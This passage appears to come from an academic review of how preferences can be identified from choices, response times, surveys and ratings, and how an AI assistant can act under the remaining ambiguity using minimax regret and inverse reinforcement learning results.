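A few choices the traveller made herself would show which of the two recovered sets of preferences was hers and which was her assistant's. Resolving many other ambiguities also requires a new kind of data, and each kind depends on a new assumption. Asking people what they expect separates their beliefs from their preferences if they answer honestly. Observing them in several environments narrows down their rewards if those rewards stay the same. Before collecting data, an analyst should therefore ask which ambiguity the data would remove and what assumption they would require.

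### How noise can hide a preference

People often choose differently when they face the same two options again. Economists usually assume that the difference in utility between the options varies from one occasion to the next around a true average. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) points out that we can't infer from choices alone which option has the higher average utility unless we make assumptions about this variation. Without them, the option someone picks more often could have the lower average.

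They give the example of a person who chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a gamble with a 1 in 20 chance of winning 20. Her utility for an amount *m* is *m* to the power α, so the sure payment is always worth 1 and the gamble is worth 20^α/20. Her taste for risk, α, changes with her mood and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4. She takes the gamble when α is above 1, which happens 40 per cent of the time. The gamble is worth 0.83 less than the sure payment when she is most cautious and 2.31 more when she is boldest. On average it is worth about 0.05 more, although she usually turns it down. An analyst who assumed that the noise was symmetric would conclude that she preferred the sure payment.

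The example also depends on a normalisation that gives a payment of 1 the same utility in every mood. If we instead give a payment of 20 a utility of 1 in every mood, her choices stay the same, but the sure payment's average utility is now higher by about 0.05. To say which option she prefers on average, we need a way to compare how strongly she feels on different occasions.

### What the speed of a choice adds

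Experiments in psychology and economics have found that people decide faster when one option is much better for them than the other. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that decision time depends only on the size of the utility difference at that moment, and that a larger difference always means a faster choice. Under this assumption, decision times provide the missing comparison of utility differences between occasions.

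Suppose she picks option *x* with probability *p* and option *y* otherwise. Let *F*ₓ(*t*) be the share of her choices of *x* that take no longer than *t*, and define *F*ᵧ(*t*) in the same way for *y*. Her average utility for *x* is at least as high as for *y* if

*p* · *F*ₓ(*t*) ≥ (1 − *p*) · *F*ᵧ(*t*) for every time *t*.

She must have picked *x* at least as often as *y* within any time limit we set. The table shows two travellers who each receive the same offer 100 times and accept it 60 times.

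| Time limit | First traveller accepts | First traveller refuses | Second traveller accepts | Second traveller refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 20 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 seconds | 45 | 25 | 35 | 38 |
| None | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

The first traveller accepts more often than she refuses within every time limit, so on average she prefers to accept. The second accepts just as often overall, but most of her quick answers are refusals. She may slightly favour the offer on most days and strongly dislike it on the others, so we cannot tell which option she prefers on average.

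The condition works because every time limit corresponds to some size of utility difference, *s*. Answers within the limit are those in which the difference exceeded *s* in one direction or the other. If *v* is the utility of accepting minus that of refusing, its average is

E[*v*] = ∫ [*P*(*v* > *s*) − *P*(*v* < −*s*)] d*s*,

where the integral runs over all *s* from zero upwards. For the first traveller, the expression in brackets is never negative, so the average cannot be negative either. We don't need to know how many seconds correspond to a given difference.

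In the gambling example, the condition would prevent the mistake but would not show which option she prefers. She takes the sure payment more often overall, but the largest differences all favour the gamble, so her very fastest choices would be gambles. Neither option leads at every time limit, so the condition is not met. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) report in *Time is Knowledge* that just over 60 per cent of the noisy choices in one existing dataset meet the condition and so reveal a preference.

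The condition also assumes that people take equally long to choose either option when they prefer it equally strongly. This assumption fails if refusing takes an extra click. Benkert and colleagues show how to adjust the response times for one option, and suggest checking whether the conclusion holds under several plausible adjustments.

### Predicting choices nobody has observed

If we assume symmetric noise, response times can also rank two options a person has never compared. Suppose the traveller usually picks a direct train over a slow one, and a scenic train over the same slow one. These choices don't show whether she prefers the direct train or the scenic one. But if she picks the direct train quickly and takes longer to pick the scenic one, the direct train is probably further above the slow one in her ranking.

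We find the time by which she has picked the direct train in half of all trials, including those in which she picked the slow one. With symmetric noise, the utility difference exceeds its average in half of the trials, so this time corresponds to the average difference. We do the same for the scenic train, and the train with the shorter time has the higher average utility. Comparing the average times of her choices would be unreliable because it ignores how often she picked each train.

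*Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, by Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, tested the method on two existing experiments in which people chose repeatedly between lotteries. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each, and in the other, 30 people made 200 each. The paper used choices involving one reference lottery to predict choices between the others.

| Method | Correct predictions, 60 people | Correct predictions, 30 people |
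|---|---|---|
| Response times with symmetric noise | 76% | 72% |
| Best of four standard methods | 60% | 59% |

The method had earlier predicted 81 per cent of choices between snacks. But the standard methods it was compared with differ from it in two ways. They ignore response times, and they assume that a formula with a single measure of risk aversion describes each person's utility, so the improvement need not come from response times alone. When Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani added a stronger assumption about noise to predict how often people would choose each lottery, the new method no longer did consistently better.

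In *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times*, Chabris, Laibson and Morris studied choices between money now and money later. They used response times alone to estimate how much people discount the future, and the results were almost identical to estimates from the choices themselves.

### When a fast choice is not a strong preference

A person may also answer quickly because she isn't paying attention. *Response time and decision making* reports that people who make mistakes tend to take less time. If the traveller refuses offers within a second because she doesn't read them, the method treats her refusals as evidence of strong preferences. The method is therefore safer when the analyst has evidence that people read the options.

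Decision speed does not reveal a motive either. Some researchers have inferred that certain choices are intuitive because people make them quickly. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, object that speed also depends on how strongly a person prefers one option to the other. Someone who quickly gives €5 to a stranger may be acting on impulse, or may find the choice easy because she cares a great deal about the stranger.

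Under a further assumption, response times can still help separate preferences from default effects. For the company that assigned its customers to an opt-in or opt-out policy on the use of their data, Benkert and colleagues assume that the two policies sway a truly indifferent customer equally strongly in opposite directions. She would then follow whichever default she was given and take equally long to decide under either policy.

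Suppose that this takes her six seconds, and that the policies change how much people lean towards sharing but not who leans more than whom. Then customers who agree within six seconds under opt-out really prefer to share, and those who refuse within six seconds under opt-in prefer not to. The two shares must add up to 100 per cent, so we can find the six-second cutoff from the data. If 52 per cent agree and 48 per cent refuse within that time, 52 per cent of customers prefer to share, whereas choices alone gave only a range from 40 to 65 per cent.

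Benkert and colleagues tested their approach on an experiment that also included a neutral way of presenting the choice, and their prediction came very close to what people chose under the neutral presentation. The approach would fail if people followed a default quickly out of habit. It also would not reveal a misunderstanding that people had under both policies.

### Response times in training AI systems

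In learning from human feedback, pooled comparisons from different raters do not reveal the raters' average preference, but response times could help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a rater gathers noisy impressions of two answers. The running total of these impressions drifts towards the answer she prefers at a rate *v*, the strength of her preference, and she chooses when the total reaches a threshold *b* on either side. The log-odds that she chooses the answer she prefers are then 2*bv*, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and her average response time is (*b*/*v*) tanh(*bv*).

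In the earlier example with a 60 per cent majority for answer A, A's share of choices hardly changed when the minority preferred B by 3 units instead of 6. Response times would change much more. With a threshold of 1/2, raters who choose B would take 0.15 units of time on average if the minority preferred B by 3 units, but 0.09 if it preferred B by 6.

Echenique and colleagues count each choice as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on how long the rater took, and average the results. They prove that for a given threshold, exactly one smooth set of weights recovers each rater's *v* on average, and therefore the average preference of any group. The method works even if raters are anonymous and each makes only one choice. The analyst can estimate the threshold from the fastest responses.

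Using decision speed to compare how strongly raters prefer something requires them all to share the same threshold, meaning the amount of evidence they need before choosing. Someone with a low threshold decides quickly, which could make her preference look stronger than it is. Assuming a shared threshold plays the same role as assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so decision speed doesn't provide independent evidence that one rater's unit of preference equals another's.

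To test the method, Echenique and colleagues used 13,793 choices by 98 participants between a smaller sum today and $10 later. They estimated the average weights that people put on money and delay from anonymous samples of these choices, then compared the result with the average of separate estimates for each person. With 5,000 choices, the angle between the two was about 4 degrees, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for the standard method. Both errors are small, so the experiment shows a modest gain on a simple task. The method is harder to assess for long chatbot answers, because standard datasets of comparisons between such answers don't record response times.

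Other methods need weaker assumptions. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same rater, and trains a reward model to predict larger differences in value where the rater was faster. A slow reader therefore does not appear to have weak preferences about everything. In tests with simulated response times, the method matched the standard method's performance using 61 to 83 per cent of the data. The experiments with language models used agreement between raters as the sign of a strong preference, so they are not evidence about real response times. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends response times to neural-network reward models and limits the harm from errors in the model of response times.

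### Hypothetical choices and stated reasons

Some comparisons are too expensive or harmful to carry out, but an analyst can ask about them in a survey. The analyst can ask the traveller whether she would let an assistant choose her surgeon, or how much she would pay for a ticket that the assistant found without reading her messages. Survey questions can also vary one argument of her utility function at a time, which real choices seldom do. But the analyst has to assume that people would act as they say.

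The South African giving experiment gives reason to doubt this assumption. When the money was hypothetical, men overstated their gifts by 15 percentage points and women by only 5, so the same correction would not have worked for both.

A survey designer could carry out some of the choices for real and use them to estimate a separate correction for each group. This assumes that the correction also applies to the questions that remained hypothetical. People who exaggerate their generosity to a charity may not exaggerate how much they want to choose their own surgeon, and may even understate it.

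We can also ask people why they chose as they did. In the procedural experiment at Jena, for example, many students said they preferred the dictator game because it ruled out both players getting nothing. Their choices alone could not distinguish this reason from a dislike of unequal rights.

To use such explanations, we have to assume that people know their own reasons and are willing to admit them. Someone who avoids learning whether her choice will hurt another person, so that she can keep thinking well of herself, is unlikely to say so. A stated reason is more useful if it predicts another choice. If the traveller says she refused a ticket because the assistant read her messages, the assistant can offer the same ticket without reading them. If she still refuses, her explanation was at best incomplete.

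Response times may help to identify unreliable answers. In *Who Likes It More?*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) use them to compare how strongly different groups hold a preference, and apply the method to large representative surveys. They present the method as a way to complement standard analysis by indicating when its results may be inadequate.

### Ratings of life satisfaction

Ratings can capture concerns that don't affect any choice. For example, someone may want fair courts but have no way to influence them. A reform might make her more satisfied with her life. Asking her to rate several aspects of her life, such as how fairly officials treat her and how much control she has over her time, could help show what had changed.

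The main difficulty is that people may use the scale unevenly. Suppose people who earn €20,000, €40,000 and €60,000 rate their happiness at 5, 7 and 8 on average. The second €20,000 seems to add less happiness than the first. But if people are reluctant to use the top of the scale, the true levels might be 5, 7 and 9, or 5, 7 and 10. The ratings would then be compatible with an extra euro adding less, the same or more happiness as people get richer.

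Benkert and colleagues examine this question using an online survey that recorded response times. They assume that people answer faster when their happiness is further from the point at which they would change their answer, and that this relationship is the same for every income group. If some people are generally slower, the analyst can divide their response times by the time they take to answer a routine question, such as one about their age.

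We could use response times to settle the question by comparing the middle group with an equal mixture of the other two. Suppose that within every time limit, the middle group gives at least as many "happy" answers as the mixture and no more "unhappy" ones. Then the middle group is at least as happy on average as the mixture, however we stretch the scale, so the first €20,000 adds at least as much happiness as the second.

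Under their own conditions, Benkert and colleagues clearly rejected the hypothesis that extra income adds more happiness as people get richer. They could not reject the hypothesis that it adds less, which is the usual view. These results give that view some support but do not show that it is true.

The method also depends on honest answers. If people say they are happy because they think they should be, their quick answers may look like evidence of great happiness. Even an accurate measure of happiness would not identify everything a person wants. Someone might keep a promise knowing it will make her less happy, and be willing to do the same again.

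### Why a growing dataset may not be enough

A finite amount of data may not let us get close to a preference, even if an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would identify it. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) gives an example that we can adapt to the traveller. She prefers larger savings, measured from 0 to 1, where 1 means a free ticket. The assistant asks her to compare many pairs of savings but never includes a saving of exactly 0.

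An analyst could fit her answers with a utility that is 1 for no saving, falls to 0 at a saving of 1/*k*, and then rises steadily to 1 for a free ticket. If the smallest saving in the questions is 0.05, this utility fits every answer when *k* is 20. If the assistant later asks about a saving of 0.01, the analyst can raise *k* to 100. Each estimate fits all the data so far, but the estimates approach a preference in which saving nothing is as good as a free ticket.

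The problem is more general than this example. Whatever a person's true preference and whatever questions we ask, some sequence of estimates will fit every answer and still converge to complete indifference. Chambers and colleagues prove that three conditions prevent this:

- **Local strictness.** If one option is at least as good as another, a small change to the two can make the first strictly better. This rules out whole regions of options between which she is indifferent.
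- **A closed set of candidate preferences.** If a sequence of candidates approaches a limit, that limit must also be a candidate.
- **Exhaustive questions.** The questions must eventually include options arbitrarily close to every possible one, and compare every pair of options that they use.

Any estimates that fit the data then converge to the same preference. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the analyst can choose the candidate preference that conflicts with the fewest answers. This works if the options are sampled at random from the whole range, ties almost never occur, and the person picks the better option more than half the time. The analyst doesn't need to know how often the person errs.

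How many answers this takes depends on how closely the wrong candidates fit her answers. If the closest one matches her answers 1 percentage point less often than the true preference does, instead of 10 points less often, the bound on the number of answers is 100 times as large. The bound does not apply if the set of candidates is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers to arbitrarily many questions.

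Assuming that people prefer more money to less makes these conditions much easier to meet. It rules out the traveller's strange utility, which falls as the saving rises from nothing to 1/*k*. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers and colleagues show that suitable finite experiments can recover any continuous preference that satisfies this assumption, for choices between monetary lotteries whose prizes depend on uncertain events.

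A utility function is harder to recover than a ranking because it contains more than the choices a person would make. As the three holidays example showed, estimated utilities can converge to complete indifference even when every estimate ranks the options correctly. Analysts also often want to divide utility into parts, such as a person's beliefs and the value she places on money. Andreu Mas-Colell proved that there is always a way to assign utilities so that they change only slightly when the ranking changes slightly, but these utilities may not divide into the parts an analyst wants. Chambers and colleagues prove that the parts also converge in many standard models if the analyst fixes both ends of the utility scale and assumes that people prefer more money.

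Such an assumption is harder to justify for the other arguments in *u*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *r*, *h*, *d*). Almost everyone prefers a larger saving, but more than a quarter of participants in one experiment would have paid to let someone else choose for them. If an analyst assumed that everyone wanted more control, the estimates might converge and still be wrong about these people. It would be better to test the direction of each person's preference before using it to restrict the candidates.

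The table brings together four of the main ambiguities and the data that can help to resolve them.

| Ambiguity | Data that separate the explanations | Assumption required | What stays unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness or fear: she makes a generous offer | Her offer when the other person cannot reject it | Removing the right to reject changes nothing else she cares about | Whether she gives from altruism, for the pleasure of giving or to protect her image |
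| Preference or mistake: she refuses a better deal | A paid task with a known goal, or choices and response times under opposite defaults | She errs equally often in both settings, or the defaults sway indifferent people equally | Mistakes she makes under every default, and which choice should count if she changes her mind |
| Freedom or flexibility: she pays to keep her options open | What she pays to choose between two options that are equally good to her and that she can see in full | The experiment finds her true point of indifference, and her tastes stay the same until she chooses | Whether she likes choosing or dislikes not knowing what she will get |
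| Procedure or outcome: she prefers a fairer process | Her choice between procedures with the same payoffs and probabilities | She is certain that the outcomes will be the same, and the description of an outcome leaves out the procedure | Which feature of the procedure she values, and how common the concern is among people who expect different outcomes |

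## Acting when several explanations remain

An assistant may have to act before anyone knows what its user wants. This is safe when the same action is best under every explanation that fits her behaviour. For example, a scheduler choosing between two plans for the consultant could use any of the three reward functions that fitted her evenings, because they agree on which plan is better as long as her environment stays the same. When the explanations favour different actions, the analyst has to work out how bad each mistake would be.

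### Regret over a range of values

Suppose an assistant can either rebook a user's trip without asking, which would save her 10 units of time and money, or leave the choice to her, which would save nothing. Her earlier choices show that she values making the decision herself, but they only narrow that value to between 4 and 18 units. Rebooking could therefore leave her anywhere from 6 units better off to 8 units worse off.

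The regret of an action is how much worse its result is than that of the best available action, and it depends on which explanation is true.

| | Regret if deciding is worth 4 | Regret if deciding is worth 9 | Regret if deciding is worth 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant rebooks unasked | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| The assistant leaves the choice to her | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Rebooking has a maximum regret of 8, and leaving the choice to her has a maximum regret of 6. The minimax regret rule picks the action with the smallest maximum regret, so the assistant should leave the choice to her. If a study then shows that deciding is worth at most 9 to her, rebooking is better at every value from 4 to 9. The assistant should then rebook, and it doesn't need to know the exact value.

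An analyst can also use regret to decide whether a study is worth running. Suppose a cheaper study shows only whether the value is above or below 9. If it is below, the assistant rebooks and the regret is zero; if it is above, the assistant leaves the choice to her and the regret is at most 1. The study would therefore reduce the largest possible regret from 6 to 1. But if the analyst already knew that the value was above 10, measuring it more precisely would not improve this decision.

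*Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews research on choosing studies in this way, before anyone has seen the data. Opocher explains regret by imagining a policymaker who must compensate people for every wrong decision. The worst-case regret is the most this policymaker might have to pay.

### Minimax regret or a prior

A simpler rule, avoiding the worst outcome, can make the assistant too cautious. Rebooking might make the user worse off, whereas leaving the choice to her never does, so under this rule the assistant would not rebook even if the range ran from 4 to 10.5. It would give up a possible gain of 6 to avoid a possible loss of 0.5. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) cites findings that minimising the worst loss leads to trivial recommendations when policymakers choose between treatments, which is one reason to use regret instead.

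An analyst can also assign a prior probability to each value in the range and choose the action with the better average result. The assistant should then rebook if the value of deciding averages less than 10. If every value from 4 to 18 is equally likely, the average is 11 and it should leave the choice to her. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the value is 4 and a 30 per cent chance that it is 18, the average is 8.2 and it should rebook.

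Two analysts with these priors would disagree, and more data of the same kind would not resolve their disagreement. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) explains that data never update the prior on the unidentified part of the problem, so the decision can depend on the prior even with unlimited data. A prior is easier to defend when there is evidence about similar people, such as experiments that measure the value of control. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) describes minimax regret as a reasonable choice when a prior is hard to form.

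Minimax regret doesn't require a prior, but the ends of the range determine its advice. If the highest value were 15 instead of 18, rebooking would risk a regret of only 5 and the assistant should rebook. A single far-fetched explanation that allows a value of 18 is enough to change the advice. Opocher notes that the worst cases in this kind of research are often implausible, and that critics consider this a weakness.

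A compromise is to consider several priors, find each action's highest average regret across them, and choose the action for which that figure is lowest. Suppose the value is either 4 or 18, and the analyst thinks the chance of 18 could be anywhere from 20 to 50 per cent. The average regret from rebooking is highest when that chance is 50 per cent, at 0.5 × 8 = 4. The average regret from leaving the choice to her is highest when it is 20 per cent, at 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. The assistant should therefore rebook, whereas under minimax regret without any prior it should leave the choice to her.

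All of these methods need a common unit for the different explanations. In this example, the unit is what the user would give up. Reward functions inferred from behaviour often have no such unit, so an analyst who compares regrets across them has to justify the scale of each.

### Why rewards that agree in one environment can diverge in another

Regret also has to be calculated for the environment in which the assistant will act. In an example adapted from *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a person walks across a slippery floor divided into squares. When she steps to the right, she is equally likely to land on the square to the right, the one above it or the one below it. The table shows two reward functions that depend on where she lands.

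| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| She lands directly to the right | 1 | −1 |
| She lands above that square | 1 | 2 |
| She lands below that square | 1 | 2 |
| Average for a step right on the slippery floor | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for a step right on a dry floor | 1 | −1 |

For steps to the left, all the signs are reversed. On the slippery floor, both reward functions give her an average of 1 for stepping right and −1 for stepping left, so they predict the same behaviour. On a dry floor she always lands where she aims, so she would go right under the first reward function and left under the second. An assistant that dried the floor and carried her in the direction she used to walk might take her the wrong way.

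Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises whenever the results of actions change, even slightly and in a single state. They measure how differently two reward functions rank plans on a scale from 0, for the same ranking, to 1, for opposite rankings. After such a change, some pairs of reward functions that fit the old behaviour are at a distance of 1, or as close to 1 as we like. This holds for all the standard models of behaviour, including the softmax rule.

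A change in the discount factor has the same effect. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.9 can go to the office directly or stop at a café first. Potential shaping lets us add 90 to her reward for going to the café and subtract 100 from her reward for going on to the office. The two changes cancel because the later loss is discounted to 0.9 × 100 = 90 when she sets out. With a discount factor of 0.95, the loss is discounted only to 95, so the café route becomes 5 units worse. If we had added 900 and subtracted 1,000, it would become 50 units worse. Even a small change in the discount factor can therefore reverse her choice if the rewards can be large enough.

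Restricting the possible rewards can help. If rewards depend only on the person's situation and action, not on where she ends up, the two reward functions for the slippery floor can't both be candidates, and the theorem about changed results no longer applies. But the restriction is useful only if her true reward satisfies it. This matters for assistants because they rarely act in the environment where the analyst observed the user. They can usually do things that their users can't, such as checking every train in a second.

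### Predicting decisions after a change

Sometimes we can say how much behaviour in one environment reveals about decisions in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines this for AI systems. It assumes that the observer knows the AI's goal, that the AI chooses whatever it expects to serve this goal best, and that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the original environment. The observer is uncertain only about what the AI believes would happen in a new environment.

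In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original data, 40 per cent of patients have a certain blood pressure. Among them, A helps everyone and B helps half. The AI will now treat patients who all have this blood pressure because of another drug they take. Nobody knows how the other 60 per cent of the original patients would have responded to either treatment at that blood pressure. A would therefore help between 40 and 100 per cent of the new patients, and B between 20 and 80 per cent.

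The AI might believe that A helps up to 80 percentage points more patients than B, or up to 40 points fewer, so the observer cannot rule out either choice. A doctor with the same data could still use minimax regret, which favours A because its largest possible regret is 40 points, compared with 80 for B.

Bellot and colleagues prove when an observer can rule out a decision under a known change of this kind. Observing the AI in several environments can narrow the range of possible decisions. But if the observer and the AI know that some part of the environment will change, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

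The range also widens if the assumptions hold only approximately. If the AI's beliefs about the original environment can be wrong by up to 10 percentage points, its estimate of A's advantage could be from −55 to 88 points, instead of −40 to 80. If the AI has its own idea of health, which matches the official measure for at least 90 per cent of the patients who are healthy by that measure, the range is −64 to 82. We should expect to rule out even less for people, because their goals are unknown and their beliefs are often mistaken.

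### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No model of how people choose is exactly right. Skalse and Abate show that an analyst who uses the softmax rule but gets the amount of noise wrong will still rank all plans correctly. But if the analyst is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about where actions lead, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one.

They also prove that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking of plans. Suppose someone chooses A over B 50.1 per cent of the time, but the records show 49.9 per cent. The analyst would infer the opposite preference. This mistake may not matter much, because someone who chooses almost at random usually loses little by getting B instead of A. It would matter if her choices were so noisy that she chose A only slightly more often despite valuing it much more.

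Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they show that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, one can always construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. Her behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions that appear in the data. They consider this unlikely in practice and look for conditions that rule it out.

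Their main condition is that the logarithm of the probability of each action curves downwards as the reward parameters change. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes her more likely to choose vanilla. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*,

where *D* measures how far her choice probabilities differ from the model's in the situations she meets, and *c* measures how strongly the logarithm curves. Halving *D* halves the limit on the error, so better models of people lead to better guarantees. The condition can fail even in simple navigation problems.

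Hong and colleagues tested this in simulations and with data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players land a spacecraft on a pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The analyst had to infer the pad's location from their play. The error in the inferred location shrank as the assumed model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards a program that imitated them. There was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

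These results are compatible with those of Skalse and Abate. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify the reward, which in their experiments depends on a single unknown number. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, which leaves many more ways to be wrong. Hong and colleagues also measure the error in the reward itself, and warn that small errors in the reward can cause large losses in some new environments.

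Ordinary modelling mistakes can still do serious harm. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that inference was far worse when the analyst wrongly assumed people were noisily rational than when the analyst modelled their irrationality correctly. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she has not noticed a large one further away. An analyst who assumes she saw both will conclude that the distant reward cannot be worth much more to her.

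As a precaution, the analyst can calculate regret under several models of the person. In the rebooking example, the lower end of the range might depend on how the analyst models the user's attitude to risk. If another plausible model lowers it from 4 to 1, the maximum regret from leaving the choice to her is 9. The maximum from rebooking is still 8, so rebooking becomes the minimax-regret choice. When the advice changes this easily, the analyst has reason to collect more data or ask the user.

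### Whether every preference should count

Now suppose that nothing remains ambiguous. The user books travel for her whole team, and making the decisions herself is worth 18 units to her: 9 from planning the trips and 9 from the pleasure of power over her colleagues. Rebooking would save her 10 units. If both motives count, the assistant should leave the choice to her, since 18 is more than 10. If her taste for power doesn't count, deciding is worth only 9 and the assistant should rebook. We can't settle whether to count it by learning more about her preferences.

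*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the dominant view in AI alignment, which is that an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and an AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. A good argument for this view is that the alternative lets somebody else decide which of a person's wants deserve respect. If a developer or a majority can dismiss a taste for power, they can also dismiss an unpopular religion or a strange hobby. Satisfying preferences also need not mean serving selfishness, because people care about fairness, promises and each other.

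The preference view also has an answer to spite, because the victim's preferences count too. In the earlier example, spiteful Carla would gain 1.5 units of utility if David lost his €6, while David would lose 3. If we can compare their utilities, an assistant that maximised the total would refuse to help her. But three neighbours like Carla would gain 4.5 units between them, and the assistant would have to take David's money. If the assistant went by willingness to pay, it would take the money for Carla alone, since she would pay up to €16.50 and David has only €6. Defenders of the view could exclude spite from the total, but they would need a reason that doesn't come from adding up preferences.

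Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such a reason has to come from norms. Expected utility theory covers how to pursue preferences consistently, but not which preferences are acceptable. They also argue that people construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons, and that preferences change over time and with context, so a study might identify a preference that the person would soon abandon. They propose that each AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards.

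In the travel example, the colleagues would then have a say in what the assistant may do. They could accept a rule that lets the user plan their trips because she does it well, but they would have no reason to accept one that lets her inconvenience them because she enjoys it. This approach protects David no matter how many spiteful neighbours he has, because he would never agree to a standard that let them take his money for pleasure.

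When standards are negotiated, powerful groups may obtain ones that suit them, some of the people affected may be excluded, and the participants bring their own spite and desire for power. A standard can also impose the majority's tastes on someone whose choices harm nobody. These are good reasons to defer to the user's preferences when a decision affects only her, and a sensible standard for assistants would probably require this too. The case for negotiated standards is stronger when a preference is about controlling or harming other people, because the preference view can't protect David without some outside standard.

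Excluding some preferences would make identification harder. An assistant that counted all of the user's motives would only need to know that deciding is worth 18 units to her. To exclude her taste for power, it would also need to know that 9 of those units come from that taste.
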